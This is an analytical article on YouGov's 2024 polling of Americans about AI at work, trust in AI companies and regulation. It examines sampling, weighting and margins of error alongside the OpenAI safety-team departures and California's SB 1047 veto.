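# YouGov polling of Americans on AI, April to September 2024: work, trust and safety testing

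## How YouGov polled Americans about AI, and what happened between April and September 2024

YouGov is a polling company that surveys members who have signed up to answer questions online. Between April and September 2024 it published several US polls on artificial intelligence (AI), covering AI at work, confidence in the companies that build it, and government regulation. That May, the two leaders of a safety team resigned from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In late August the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety measures from developers of the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

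To judge whether the poll results were reactions to the news, it helps to know how YouGov turns answers from a panel of volunteers into percentages, and on which days people answered.

### From volunteers to a sample

YouGov selects its respondents from an opt-in panel, people who signed up to answer surveys online. Any adult can join, but YouGov decides whom to invite to each survey and rewards members with points worth a small amount of money, as its *Methodology* explains. New members confirm by email that they want to join, and YouGov checks that they are not already on the panel. Because members volunteer, the panel is not a probability sample, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection.

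YouGov tries to make up for this before the interviews through sample matching. For *AI and Employment* (2024), a poll conducted March 15–18, YouGov drew a random sample, stratified by gender, age, race, education, region and voter registration, from the 2019 American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey. This sample shows what kinds of people a representative poll should contain. YouGov then looks for panel members who resemble the people in the sample, and sends the questionnaire only to panel members. YouGov (2024) reasons that if people who are alike on many known traits tend to be alike in other ways too, replacing one with another should do little harm.

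This relies on an assumption statisticians call ignorability, which is that among people with the same measured traits, those who joined the panel would answer no differently from those who did not. That is a lot to assume for questions about AI. Someone who fills in web surveys for points is probably more at ease with software than a neighbor of the same age, education and voting record who does not, and none of the matching traits captures that difference. YouGov's response is that people with internet access now hold mostly the same views as people without it. That may be true of party politics, but it is less reassuring for questions about how often people use AI tools.

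After the interviews, YouGov counts some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population. It weighted *AI and Jobs* (2024), its poll of August 8–10, by gender, age, race, education, voter registration, turnout and vote in the 2020 presidential election, and party identification. For party identification, YouGov used each member's last answer before November 1, 2022, and matched the sample to the split at that time (33% Democratic, 31% Republican), so people who changed their party label during the 2024 campaign could not change the sample's party balance. The weights averaged 1 and ranged from 0.052 to 6.583, so the most heavily weighted respondent counted about 127 times as much as the least heavily weighted.

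### The margin of error

The margin of error is the range, in percentage points, within which sampling chance alone would place 95% of results. Uneven weights widen it, because a poll in which a few people count for a lot is about as precise as a smaller poll with equal weights. YouGov's formula, which it printed in a September poll for a client, Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), therefore combines the number of respondents with the spread of the weights. The August poll had 1,098 respondents and weights with a standard deviation of 0.863 around their mean of 1:

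0.98 × √((1 + 0.863²) / 1,098) = 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points

The 0.98 is 1.96 times 0.5. In a bell curve, 95% of values fall within 1.96 standard errors of the mean, and 0.5 is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer when opinion splits evenly. The printed formula rounds 0.98 up to 1. The August poll's margin would be 3.0 points with equal weights. With its actual weights, the poll is as precise as an unweighted sample of about 630 people. The weights in the March 15–18 poll were more uneven, with a standard deviation of 1.031, and its margin was 4.3 points with 1,066 respondents.

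The 3.9-point margin of error applies to answers near 50% in the topline, the result for the whole sample. For an answer that 10% of the sample gave, the margin is about 2.3 points. Smaller groups have larger margins. YouGov put several of the August questions only to the 434 respondents with jobs. If their weights were as uneven as those of the full sample of 1,098, the margin for this group would be 6.2 points. In the poll, 48% of workers expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry. With that margin, the share among all American workers could be anywhere from about 42% to 54%.

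Crosstabs, the tables that split a result by group such as party or age, rely on even smaller samples. Exactly 100 of the workers in the August poll were Republicans, which gives a margin of error of about 13 points. That seems to be YouGov's minimum, since it prints an asterisk instead of a percentage for groups of fewer than 100.

A change between two polls carries the sampling error of both. The margin of error on the change is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. For the full samples of March 15–18 and August 8–10, that is √(4.3² + 3.9²), or 5.8 points. For two groups the size of the August workforce, it is nearly 9 points.

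YouGov's polls of March 2024 show how much noise this allows. Within eight days, the company asked four samples the same question about what effects AI would have on society. In the first survey, of March 14–18, which YouGov (2024) wrote up in an article on Americans' caution about AI, 42% chose "somewhat negative" or "very negative". The share was 47% in the second, of March 15–18, and 41% in YouGov's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), from March 19–21. The share expecting positive effects ranged from 27% in the first survey to 32% in the second, with 29% in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), from March 18–21.

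Pessimism probably did not drop six points in a few days. That gap is about as large as chance would produce between two such samples, and chance is more likely to produce it here because it separates the highest and lowest of three figures. Question order may have added to it. As printed, the March 19–21 questionnaire began with the regulation of technology companies, while the March 15–18 one began with the effects of AI. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because YouGov asked dozens of other questions in the same surveys (85 in August) and did not report them alongside these. If the 41% had come from March and the 47% from August, the same gap would have looked like the public turning against AI.

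None of this arithmetic accounts for errors from question wording or from who joins the panel. A YouGov note that HuffPost published lists both, including the possibility that matching and weighting don't fully correct for an unrepresentative panel.

### Three kinds of YouGov poll

YouGov runs several kinds of poll, though news reports often call any of them "a YouGov poll". The August poll is one of those that YouGov's editorial staff design for articles on its website. For these, YouGov interviews roughly 1,000 to 2,300 adult citizens over several days and publishes the wording, toplines and crosstabs. The largest one covered here ran on September 9–12, when YouGov (2024) asked 2,267 people, across two surveys, whether 40 industries should be more or less regulated. The overall margin of error was about 3 points, but each respondent saw a random half of the industries, so only about 1,130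 people rated AI and the margin on that answer is nearer 4 points. YouGov's guide for readers suggests a margin of 4 points for a sample of 1,000 and 2 to 2.5 points for 2,000, but the second figure is too low, because doubling a sample only divides the margin by √2.

YouGov also asks daily questions, each put to several thousand adults on a single day, and publishes the results by the next weekday. YouGov's *If you allowed an AI chatbot to help make your decisions* (2024) had 5,007 respondents on November 21, 2024, and YouGov's *How often do you think you would be able to differentiate* (2023), about telling AI voices from human ones, had 7,316 on April 20, 2023. Samples that large have little sampling error. But the daily questions are weighted on fewer variables than the article polls, using age, gender, race, education and party but not past vote. They also aim to represent all adults,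 while the article polls cover only citizens. While a question is open, the website shows a live, unweighted count that includes answers from any visitor. YouGov excludes those visitors from the final result.

In a commissioned poll, an outside client pays for the questions and decides whether and how to publish the results. The client often has a stake in the answer. Economic Security Project Action, an advocacy group, commissioned the September poll of 1,136 registered voters to ask about SB 1047. Its press release, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), announced the result and described the group as a co-sponsor of the bill. The margin of error was 3.1 points, compared with 3.9 in August for almost the same number of people. YouGov weighted the September responses less heavily, leaving out party identification, and the weights had a standard deviation of only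 0.37. This explains the smaller margin, which does not guarantee that the questions were fair.

YouGov's trackers are regular surveys whose trend lines it smooths to reduce noise. The 2024 AI results that look like tracking come instead from questions that YouGov repeated in the same words at irregular intervals. According to YouGov, it asked workers in June 2023 about the number of jobs in their industry, and it asked again in March and August 2024. In September 2024 it repeated questions about regulation that it had last asked nineteen months earlier, in February 2023. Two or three readings so far apart cannot show whether opinion changed gradually or suddenly, or in which month a sudden change happened.

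### Field dates and events

| 2024 | YouGov field dates | Events |
|---|---|---|
| March 14–21 | Four polls on AI, published in April | |
| May 14–17 | | Sutskever and Leike leave OpenAI; the company disbands their team |
| May 21 | | California Senate passes SB 1047 |
| August 8–10 | Poll on AI and jobs | |
| August 28–29 | | Assembly, then Senate, give SB 1047 final passage |
| September 9–12 | Poll on regulating 40 industries | SB 1047 reaches the governor (September 9) |
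| September 11–13 | Commissioned poll on SB 1047 | |
| September 29 | | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |

Field dates are the days on which people answered a poll, and they can be well before publication. YouGov's file on AI and employment is dated April 24, less than three weeks before the first resignation at OpenAI, but its respondents had finished answering by March 18, eight weeks before the resignation.

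On May 14 OpenAI (2024) announced that its co-founder and chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, was leaving. Jan Leike resigned right after him. The two had led the company's "superalignment" team, which OpenAI had announced in July 2023 to deal with the dangers of AI far more capable than people. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as a person across most tasks) safely, but Leike was critical. He had disagreed with the leadership about its core priorities for some time, Fortune (2024) reported on May 17, until they "reached a breaking point". Quartz reported that OpenAI then confirmed to *Wired* that it had disbanded the team and would spread its work across other research groups. The team had lasted less than a year, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*.

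On May 28 Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had formed a Safety and Security Committee, with 90 days to prepare recommendations for the board. On August 26 a former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff working on long-term safety had left, including co-founder John Schulman. People who answered YouGov in August or September may or may not have been reacting to this news.

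### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It also applied to models made by fine-tuning (further training) one of these at a cost above $10 million.

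Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, make sure it could be fully shut down, and write a safety protocol explaining how the developer would test it for danger. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime.

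Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state attorney general, who could sue. Penalties for the most serious violations could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers. Ghaffary (2024) wrote in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*, on the night of the Assembly vote, that the bill called for third-party testing. The enrolled text was milder, requiring developers to test their own models and, from 2026, to have an outside auditor check their compliance each year.

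Ghaffary reported a vote of 41 to 9 that night, August 28, but FastDemocracy's page on the act (2024) lists 48 votes in favor. The Senate, which had passed an earlier version in May, agreed the next day. OpenAI, former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and several venture capital investors opposed the bill. Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, cautiously backed it after Wiener accepted some of the company's amendments. According to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), the legislature presented the bill to the governor on September 9. YouGov began its poll on regulation the same day.

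In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected above all that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. The bill's text supports his objection. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but the $100 million cost floor would have stayed, so a model trained from scratch for less would have remained outside the law regardless of its capabilities.

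He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and so put strict standards on even basic uses of a large model. That objection is weaker for the harms the bill named, because a person seeking help with a weapon could use a general-purpose chatbot as easily as a specialized system. Finally, he wanted rules that were based on evidence about what AI systems can do and that could keep up with the technology.

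Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and allowed that California might have to act without Congress. A voter who told a pollster that companies should test AI for safety did not necessarily disagree with him. On the day of the veto, he also announced that leading experts would help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). In late September 2025, California enacted a law on the largest models, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Carnegie California, 2025).

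## AI at work: how many used it, how many feared it, and which changes were real

In YouGov's poll of August 8–10, 2024, 27% of employed Americans said they used AI tools at work at least once a week, and 49% said they never did. In their own industry, 48% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 11% expected it to add jobs and 28% expected no effect. About a third were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cost them their own job or cut their hours or pay. Only 2% of all adults reported losing a job, hours or salary because AI had taken over some of their work, and 71% said neither they nor anyone they knew had.

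YouGov had asked all of these questions before. But the August answers on use, industry and worry come from only 434 workers, so most of the changes are small compared with the sampling error.

### Two different figures for the summer of 2023

YouGov (2024) wrote in its article on the August poll that the share of workers expecting fewer jobs in their industry had "steadily risen". The article put it at 29% in March 2023, 41% that July, 43% the following March and 48% in the new poll. Four months earlier, YouGov (2024) had described the March 2024 figure of 43% as a rise of 9 points since June 2023, which implies about 34% for that month.

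The April and August articles are both roughly right, because YouGov ran two polls in the summer of 2023. In YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), conducted June 1–5, 33% of workers expected fewer jobs (the one-point discrepancy is probably due to rounding). The July 20–28 poll found 41%. The April article wrongly said that YouGov had last asked the question in June. The increase to March 2024 was 9 points from June but only 2 points from July. The Hill (2024) repeated the comparison with June, which gave its readers reason to think that opinion had shifted considerably. The August article omitted the June poll.

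With June restored, there are five readings. The margins of error below are for workers alone.

| Field dates | Workers asked | Margin (points) | Expect fewer jobs in own industry | Use AI at work at least weekly | Never use AI at work | Worried about own job or pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 9–16, 2023 | about 1,000 (estimate) | about 4 | 29% | | | |
| June 1–5, 2023 | 1,027 | 3.6 | 33% | 24% | 45% | |
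| July 20–28, 2023 | 1,045 | 3.7 | 41% | 20% | 55% | 35% |
| March 15–18, 2024 | 420 | 6.9 | 43% | 25% | 51% | 35% |
| August 8–10, 2024 | 434 | 6.2 | 48% | 27% | 49% | 34% |

Some totals differ by a point from the sum of the printed answers, presumably because YouGov adds before it rounds.

### Which changes exceed sampling error

The share of workers expecting fewer jobs rose from 43% in March 2024 to 48% in August. Combining the two polls' margins of error gives a margin of √(6.9² + 6.2²), or 9.3 points, for the change. The 5-point rise is smaller than that, so it is unclear from these polls whether workers became more pessimistic.

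The 19-point rise from March 2023 is larger than the margin of error. YouGov did not report how many of the 2,000 adults in the March poll had jobs, but about half of those polled in June and July did. If the same was true in March, the margin for workers was about 4 points, and the margin on the change was √(4² + 6.2²), or 7.4 points. Even if YouGov put the question to only one of the two samples of 1,000 that made up the March poll, the margin on the change would be about 8 points.

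Most of that rise, 12 points, came by July 2023. The 7-point rise since then is just within its margin of error of 7.2 points. The new pessimists seem to have come from the workers who had expected no effect, a group that shrank from 42% in March 2023 to 25% in July and stood at 28% in August 2024. The share expecting AI to add jobs barely changed (12%, 13% and 11%).

Between YouGov's June and July 2023 polls, seven weeks apart, the share of workers expecting fewer jobs in their own industry rose by 8 points and the share who never used AI at work rose by 10. The margin of error on either change is 5.2 points. So many workers are unlikely to have given up AI that summer, and differences between the questionnaires may explain part of the changes. In June, as printed, respondents first judged how well AI would do 15 tasks, drawn from a list that included translating languages and recommending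 content, which may have reminded some workers of software they hadn't thought of as AI. They had also just answered a question about jobs in the whole country, where 54% of adults expected a decrease, so their own industry may have looked safe by comparison. In July, YouGov asked about AI use at work immediately after asking about the state of the job market.

The published July 2023 and August 2024 polls have the same six questions in the same order, so they are the best pair to compare. Weekly use at work rose from 20% to 27%. The margin of error on the change is about 6.3 points at these percentages, so the rise is slightly more than chance would usually produce. But the June 2023 figure was 24%, which suggests that July's was somewhat low, and YouGov saw "little change" between March and August 2024. Use at work probably grew slightly over the year.

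Worry about one's own job stayed at 34% or 35% throughout. The samples were so small that the true figure could have moved several points either way without the change appearing in the results.

Between July 2023 and August 2024, the largest change in YouGov's results was in the share of adults who called the US job market bad, which rose from 27% to 41%. YouGov reported that among workers who called the market bad in August, 58% expected AI to reduce jobs in their industry, compared with 32% of those who called it good. If workers' opinion of the market worsened as much as everyone else's, and this made them more pessimistic about AI, it would account for roughly 3 of the 7 points by which pessimism about AI rose over the same period, even if workers had learned nothing new about AI. The influence could also run the other way, with fear of AI making the market look worse.

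The figures on support for regulation are firmer because YouGov asked everyone. In August 2024, 56% of adults said the government should regulate the use of AI in the workplace, up from 50% in both March and July 2023. Opposition fell from 24% to 21% and then to 18% across the three polls. The 6-point rise in support since July 2023 is larger than chance would explain, given a margin of error of 4.7 points on the change, but the question named no particular rule that people might have disliked. In March 2023, support was highest among workers who used AI most, at 75% of those who used it very often compared with 46% of those who never did.

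### Party and age groups

The August poll included 166 Democratic workers and 168 independents, so the margin of error is about 10 points for each group, compared with 13 for the 100 Republicans. By age, there were 139 workers under 30, 96 aged 30 to 44, 165 aged 45 to 64, and 34 aged 65 or over. YouGov published no results for workers aged 30 to 44 or those 65 and over. In March it had only 50 workers under 30 and left them out, so workers aged 45 to 64 are the only age group with published results in both 2024 polls.

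Changes in workers' worry about AI between March and August were within the margin of error for both parties. The share worried about losing their job, hours or pay to AI went from 44% to 34% among Democratic workers, with a margin on the change of about 15 points, and from 30% to 42% among Republican workers, with a margin of about 18. The gap between the parties swung by 22 points, also within its margin of about 24.

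In August, 36% of Democratic workers expected the number of jobs in their own industry to decrease, compared with 54% of Republicans and 56% of independents. The 18-point gap between Democrats and Republicans only just exceeds its 16-point margin of error. Democrats were also the least pessimistic group in July 2023 and March 2024, so the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

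In the August sample of all adults, 63% of the 395 Democrats wanted the government to regulate AI at work, as did 52% of the 405 independents and 52% of the 297 Republicans who answered. The margin of error for Republicans was 7.5 points, so the poll does not establish that most of them agreed. Support had changed most among independents, rising 11 points from 41% in July 2023, which is more than the margin of error of about 8 points for that change.

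### Fear for the industry and fear for oneself

More workers expected AI to reduce jobs in their industry (48%) than worried about their own job or pay (34%). These answers are consistent, because someone who thinks an industry of a million people will lose 50,000 jobs should answer "decrease" but may still have good reason to feel safe. The industry question also asked for a prediction, while the personal one asked how concerned people were, so a worker about to retire might expect AI to take over the job and not mind.

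Other surveys found the same pattern. Pew Research Center's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023) found that in December 2022 about six in ten adults expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally over the next 20 years, but only 28% expected one on themselves. In a November 2023 survey of 737 people in the labor force by Rutgers University's Heldrich Center (2024), 71% were concerned about AI's impact on jobs, while 30% of those employed were concerned that their own job or occupation would disappear. In YouGov's March 2024 poll, 56% of adults thought AI would decrease job opportunities, 43% of workers expected fewer jobs in their industry, and 35% worried about their own jobs. Some of this gap may be people's wishful thinking about themselves, but these surveys can't measure how much, because a gap would appear even if every worker judged the risk correctly.

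In the March poll, YouGov also found that 46% of workers who ever used AI on the job worried about their own job or pay, compared with 26% of those who never used it. The groups probably had about 175 and 215 members, which gives a margin of error of roughly 14 points on the difference, so the 20-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Using AI may make people worry by showing them what it can do. Or people may use AI mostly in jobs where it can already do part of the work, so users have more to fear. Age could also explain some of the link between use and worry. In July 2023, YouGov found that 37% of workers under 30 used AI at work at least weekly and 45% worried about their job or pay. Among workers aged 45 to 64, 8% used it that often and 27% worried. YouGov did not publish the breakdown by age and use together that is needed to separate these explanations.

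When YouGov asked workers in March 2024 about the next 30 years, 50% said humans would still primarily do jobs like theirs, 27% said AI would, and 24% weren't sure. Adults as a whole were more likely to expect AI to increase business profits (49%) than workers' pay (8%).

YouGov has a separate survey on automation, which asks working adults twice a year how worried they are that their work could be automated within their lifetime. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) charts the results from January 2021 to January 2026. Its regular schedule makes the survey better suited to following trends than five readings at odd intervals, and it began almost two years before ChatGPT came out. But its levels should not be compared with the 34% from August 2024, because a lifetime is a much longer horizon than most people have in mind when they think about losing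 their current job. The horizon can matter a lot. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll from August of that year, 22% of workers were worried about AI's impact on their current job, but 35% of people who had not retired were worried about its impact on their future career.

### Was the level of use about right?

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that 24% of workers had used generative AI for their job in the previous week and about 11% had used it every workday. YouGov, polling in the same month as the paper's survey, found 27% using AI tools at work at least weekly and 11% at least daily.

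The two surveys agree closely even though they asked different things. Bick and colleagues asked only about generative AI, which they defined for respondents as AI that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. YouGov asked about "artificial intelligence (AI) tools" without defining the term. The economists' 3,216 workers were all between 18 and 64, while YouGov's could be older. The economists also counted use during one week, whereas YouGov asked how often people used the tools.

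The two surveys differ much more on occasional use. About 45% of workers in YouGov's survey used AI at some frequency, including 10% who used it less than once a month, but only 28% of those surveyed by Bick and colleagues said they used generative AI for their job. Someone who tried a chatbot twice last year might reasonably answer no to that question and still pick "less frequently than monthly" from a list. Some workers may also have counted other software under YouGov's looser term. It is therefore safer to say that a quarter of workers used AI weekly that summer than that nearly half used it.

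The agreement between the two surveys doesn't show whether online volunteers use AI more than other people, because both surveyed online volunteers. Bick and colleagues used a panel run by the survey company Qualtrics. Before weighting, that panel had too many managers, about 49% of whom used generative AI at work. The economists corrected for this by weighting on occupation. YouGov doesn't weight on occupation, so if its panel also has too many managers, its figure for AI use is too high.

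A different questionnaire could give a much higher number. In January 2024, 36% of adults said they used AI at least weekly at their current or previous workplace, according to Verasight's *More than half of Americans never use AI at work* (2024). YouGov's figure two months later was 25% of workers.

### Levels in 2025 and 2026

The best evidence of growth since then comes from a question about AI use in general, not only at work. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), from April 1–5, 39% of adults used AI tools at least weekly, up from 25% in March 2024 and 20% in June 2023. YouGov worded the question the same way each time, and the 14-point rise since March 2024 is far larger than its margin of error of 5.8 points. The share of adults who had ever used AI to help with work tasks rose more slowly, from 22% to 29%.

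Figures for AI use at work are harder to compare. In August 2025, 39% of people with jobs or in education told YouGov that they used AI at least weekly for work or study, up from 27% in an earlier poll. Some of that increase is probably real, but the newer question included students and offered different answer options. The change in the share who were worried, from 34% to 22% in the year to August 2025, does not show that worry fell, because the earlier question was about losing a job, hours or pay, and the later one was about AI's "impact" on a current job.

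In a March 2026 survey by the research group Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, half of the employed people who had used AI in the past week used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks (Epoch AI, 2026). The sample came from a panel that was recruited by selecting addresses at random, which avoids some of the doubts about samples of volunteers.

Expectations about jobs have also worsened. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 70% of adults expected AI to decrease the number of job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025 on the same question. That question is about jobs in general, so its results are best compared with the 54% of adults who said in June 2023 that they expected fewer US jobs, rather than the 48% of workers who said in August 2024 that they expected fewer in their own industry.

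## Trust in AI companies and the OpenAI departures of May 2024

In YouGov's poll of March 19–21, 2024, eight weeks before Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, 28% of adults had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence that technology companies would develop AI responsibly. Another 61% had little or none, and 11% weren't sure. YouGov also asked about the government's ability to regulate AI effectively; 26% were confident and 65% were not.

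YouGov does not seem to have repeated its question about trust in AI companies soon after the departures, which would have been necessary to find out whether they lowered trust. Two other polls came out within days of the departures, but in one an advocacy group told people the news before asking what they thought, and respondents to the other probably answered before the resignations.

### Little confidence in companies or in government

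The 28% may be slightly low because of the order of the questions. In the questionnaire as printed, YouGov first asked people about ten possible laws on technology, including laws on personal data, monopolies and content about suicide that platforms show to minors. Some respondents probably still had social media in mind when they reached the question about companies developing AI. A repeat without the earlier questions could have produced a higher figure even if nobody's trust had changed.

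At least 26% of adults lacked confidence in both the companies and the government, because the shares lacking confidence in each, 61% and 65%, add up to 126%. YouGov did not publish the overlap, which could be as large as 61%.

In any poll on AI regulation, some supporters may want rules because they distrust companies, yet expect little from those rules because they doubt the government's ability to regulate. In the same March poll, 58% wanted more regulation of the technology industry, so at least 23% of adults wanted this while having little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI. They wanted a check on companies, and may well have preferred an outside auditor or the courts to a government agency. A scandal at an AI company could also raise support for regulation without raising confidence in the government.

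Later surveys found the same combination. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in the comparison. Yet 41% thought federal regulation would not go far enough, while 27% thought it would go too far. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the public as increasingly doubtful that the federal government can regulate AI properly, citing Fox News polls in which confidence fell from 39% in 2023 to 36% in 2026. That drop is weak evidence of a trend, because the change between two polls of 1,000 people each would have a margin of error of more than 4 points.

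### What YouGov asked, and what it did not

YouGov does not seem to have published a repeat of the confidence question, or any daily question about OpenAI, from May to September 2024, so there is no public before-and-after measure of trust in AI companies. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026), a daily question from November 13, 2026, can't serve as a repeat because it is about the people who run the companies. YouGov also sells BrandIndex, which tracks brands daily on 16 measures. If it covered OpenAI in May 2024, its scores from that month would be better evidence than anything YouGov published.

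Even repeating the March question might not have revealed an effect. The margin of error at 28% is about 3.6 points, so only a change of more than 5 points in a second poll of the same size would have exceeded sampling error. If one adult in five had heard about the departures, and half of the confident people among them had lost their confidence, the 28% figure would have dropped by less than 3 points.

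The one-in-five figure is only a guess, but some people had not heard of OpenAI at all. In a Caltech survey that seems to date from 2025 or later, 74% of registered voters had heard of it, compared with at least 92% for Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta. The departures were also spread over months, so it is hard to say when the period before them ended. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April, told Fortune that people were "individually giving up" over the course of 2024.

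On May 3, eleven days before Sutskever's departure, 12,841 adults answered a daily YouGov question about whether AI companies should be allowed to train their models on the open internet. In YouGov's *Do you think that AI companies should or should not be allowed* (2024), 20% thought they should, 44% thought they should not, and 36% weren't sure. With samples of that size, the margin of error on a change between two days is about 1.4 points, so a daily question like this one would have been sensitive enough to detect a small shift.

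Respondents were told that the open internet "includes large amounts of copyrighted data", which probably made some of them less willing to allow the practice. The large "not sure" share suggests that many had no settled opinion. In its article on the results, YouGov reported similar opposition among Democrats (43%) and Republicans (48%). It also reported that 28% of adults thought AI companies rarely or never asked permission to use material, while 22% thought they always or usually did, although the question was about how often companies *have* permission from copyright holders. YouGov also asked people to set their own opinion aside and predict the outcome of the lawsuits that creators had brought against AI companies. In response, 40% expected the creators to win and 18% expected them to lose.

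All of that concerns a single business practice and predates the resignations. YouGov's closest before-and-after measure is a broader question about AI's effects on society. In the poll of March 19–21, 41% of adults expected those effects to be negative, and the share was 42% and 47% in two other YouGov polls that month. By the poll of November 27–December 3, 2024, it had fallen to 34%. Even measured from 41%, the 7-point drop is larger than its margin of error of about 5.5 points. People may still have thought less of OpenAI after the departures, but they were not more pessimistic about AI's effects on society by the winter.

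### The AI Policy Institute's poll of May 18

The day after news broke that OpenAI had disbanded its superalignment team, the AI Policy Institute polled 1,089 registered voters about the company. The institute campaigns for government action against catastrophic risks from AI and says it exists to "both gauge and shape public opinion". Its press release, *Americans Concerned About ChatGPT-4o Launch, Support Federal Legislation*, gives a margin of error of 5.2 points, compared with 3.0 points for an unweighted sample of the same size. If the difference is due to weighting, the poll was only about as precise as an unweighted sample of 355 people.

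The release names no polling firm, and there is no evidence that YouGov conducted the poll. The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey*, which reports a May 3 poll, probably also from 2024, describes an online sample "fielded over web panels" and doesn't name a firm either. The institute ran its own survey for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) on opt-in panels supplied by the company Cint, and may have worked similarly in 2024.

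Respondents watched clips from OpenAI's live demonstrations of GPT-4o, the model it had just launched. Afterwards 57% said they were worried and 24% that they were excited. The institute also told respondents that many safety researchers had left OpenAI and that the company had disbanded its long-term risk team. It added Leike's complaint that his team had not received the resources it needed while OpenAI put new products first. (In his own words, as Fortune quoted them, safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".)

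After hearing this, 47% said the developments made them view OpenAI less favorably, 44% said they made no difference, and 9% said they made them view it more favorably. The 3-point lead of "less favorably" over "no difference" is far smaller than its margin of error of about 10 points. The AI Policy Institute also reported that:

- 59% said the developments strengthened the case for government regulation of AI companies;
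- 67% wanted OpenAI to focus more on safety than on product development, after hearing arguments for both;
- 77% wanted the government to mandate safety testing of powerful models rather than leave testing to the companies, including 82% of Democrats, 79% of Republicans and 71% of independents.

The institute had just told everyone in the sample about the departures, so these answers show how voters react to a short, critical account of them but not how many had already noticed the news. Outside the poll, the departures could only have changed the minds of people who had heard about them.

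Asking whether news makes someone view a company less favorably also does not measure a change very well. A person who already disliked OpenAI can pick "less favorably" to express disapproval, and a person who forgets the story by the following week counts the same as one who cancels a subscription. A better design would have given the account to a random half of the sample and asked both halves to rate OpenAI. The difference between their ratings would be the effect of the information. To estimate the effect on the public, the institute would also have needed to begin by asking respondents how much they had already heard.

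Without such a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how much of the 77% support for mandatory testing was due to the departures, the videos or opinions that people already held. The same problem affects the company ratings in the release's opening paragraph, where 52% had an unfavorable opinion of OpenAI while 54% had a favorable one of Microsoft and 61% of Google, because respondents had just heard about OpenAI's troubles. Perhaps more surprisingly, 44% said the news made no difference.

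The AI Policy Institute had also run a poll on November 29–30, 2023, after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, then took him back. In *Americans Believe Sam Altman Saga Underscores Need for Government Regulations*, the institute's director, Daniel Colson, said the affair had made it "abundantly clear to Americans" that they could not rely on private industry to govern AI. If he was right, many people had already reached that conclusion six months before the departures, so there were fewer people whose minds Leike's resignation could change.

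### Reputation scores that came out in May

On May 23, nine days after Sutskever left, Axios published the 2024 Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks well-known companies by reputation. OpenAI scored 71.8, down 5.8 points from 2023, which was one of the largest drops on the list, according to Axios' *Americans don't trust social media companies with AI* (2024). It scored well above Meta (59.6) and X (58.8) but below Microsoft (77.5) and the chipmaker Nvidia (81.2).

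The departures may have come too late to explain OpenAI's drop, despite the ranking's publication date. For the 2026 edition, Harris Poll (2026) collected its ratings between February 13 and March 3, and Axios published them on May 19. If the 2024 edition kept to a similar schedule, people rated OpenAI around March, about two months before Sutskever and Leike resigned. Altman's firing in November 2023, which Axios mentions, could have contributed, but so could anything else that happened to OpenAI between the two surveys.

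The drop was probably real. Harris Poll had about 325 people rate each company in 2026. With samples of that size, and assuming individual ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on a change would be about 3 points. But the raters all said they were at least somewhat familiar with the company, so the score does not measure the whole public's opinion.

### Later readings

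YouGov asked a different question about the AI industry's conduct in a poll of December 10–13, 2024. In *Industry Evaluations* (2024), 37% of adults agreed that the AI industry generally acts in the best interests of Americans, 49% disagreed and 15% weren't sure. Agreement was higher for 16 of the 23 industries on the list, including the technology industry as a whole, at 59%.

The 28% in March and the 37% in December do not show that trust recovered. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, which would have raised the December figure. A company can also serve Americans' interests, for example by making useful products, and still be careless about risk. Comparing groups within the December poll is safer. In that poll, 58% of adults under 30 agreed, compared with 24% of those aged 65 and over, a gap about three times its margin of error.

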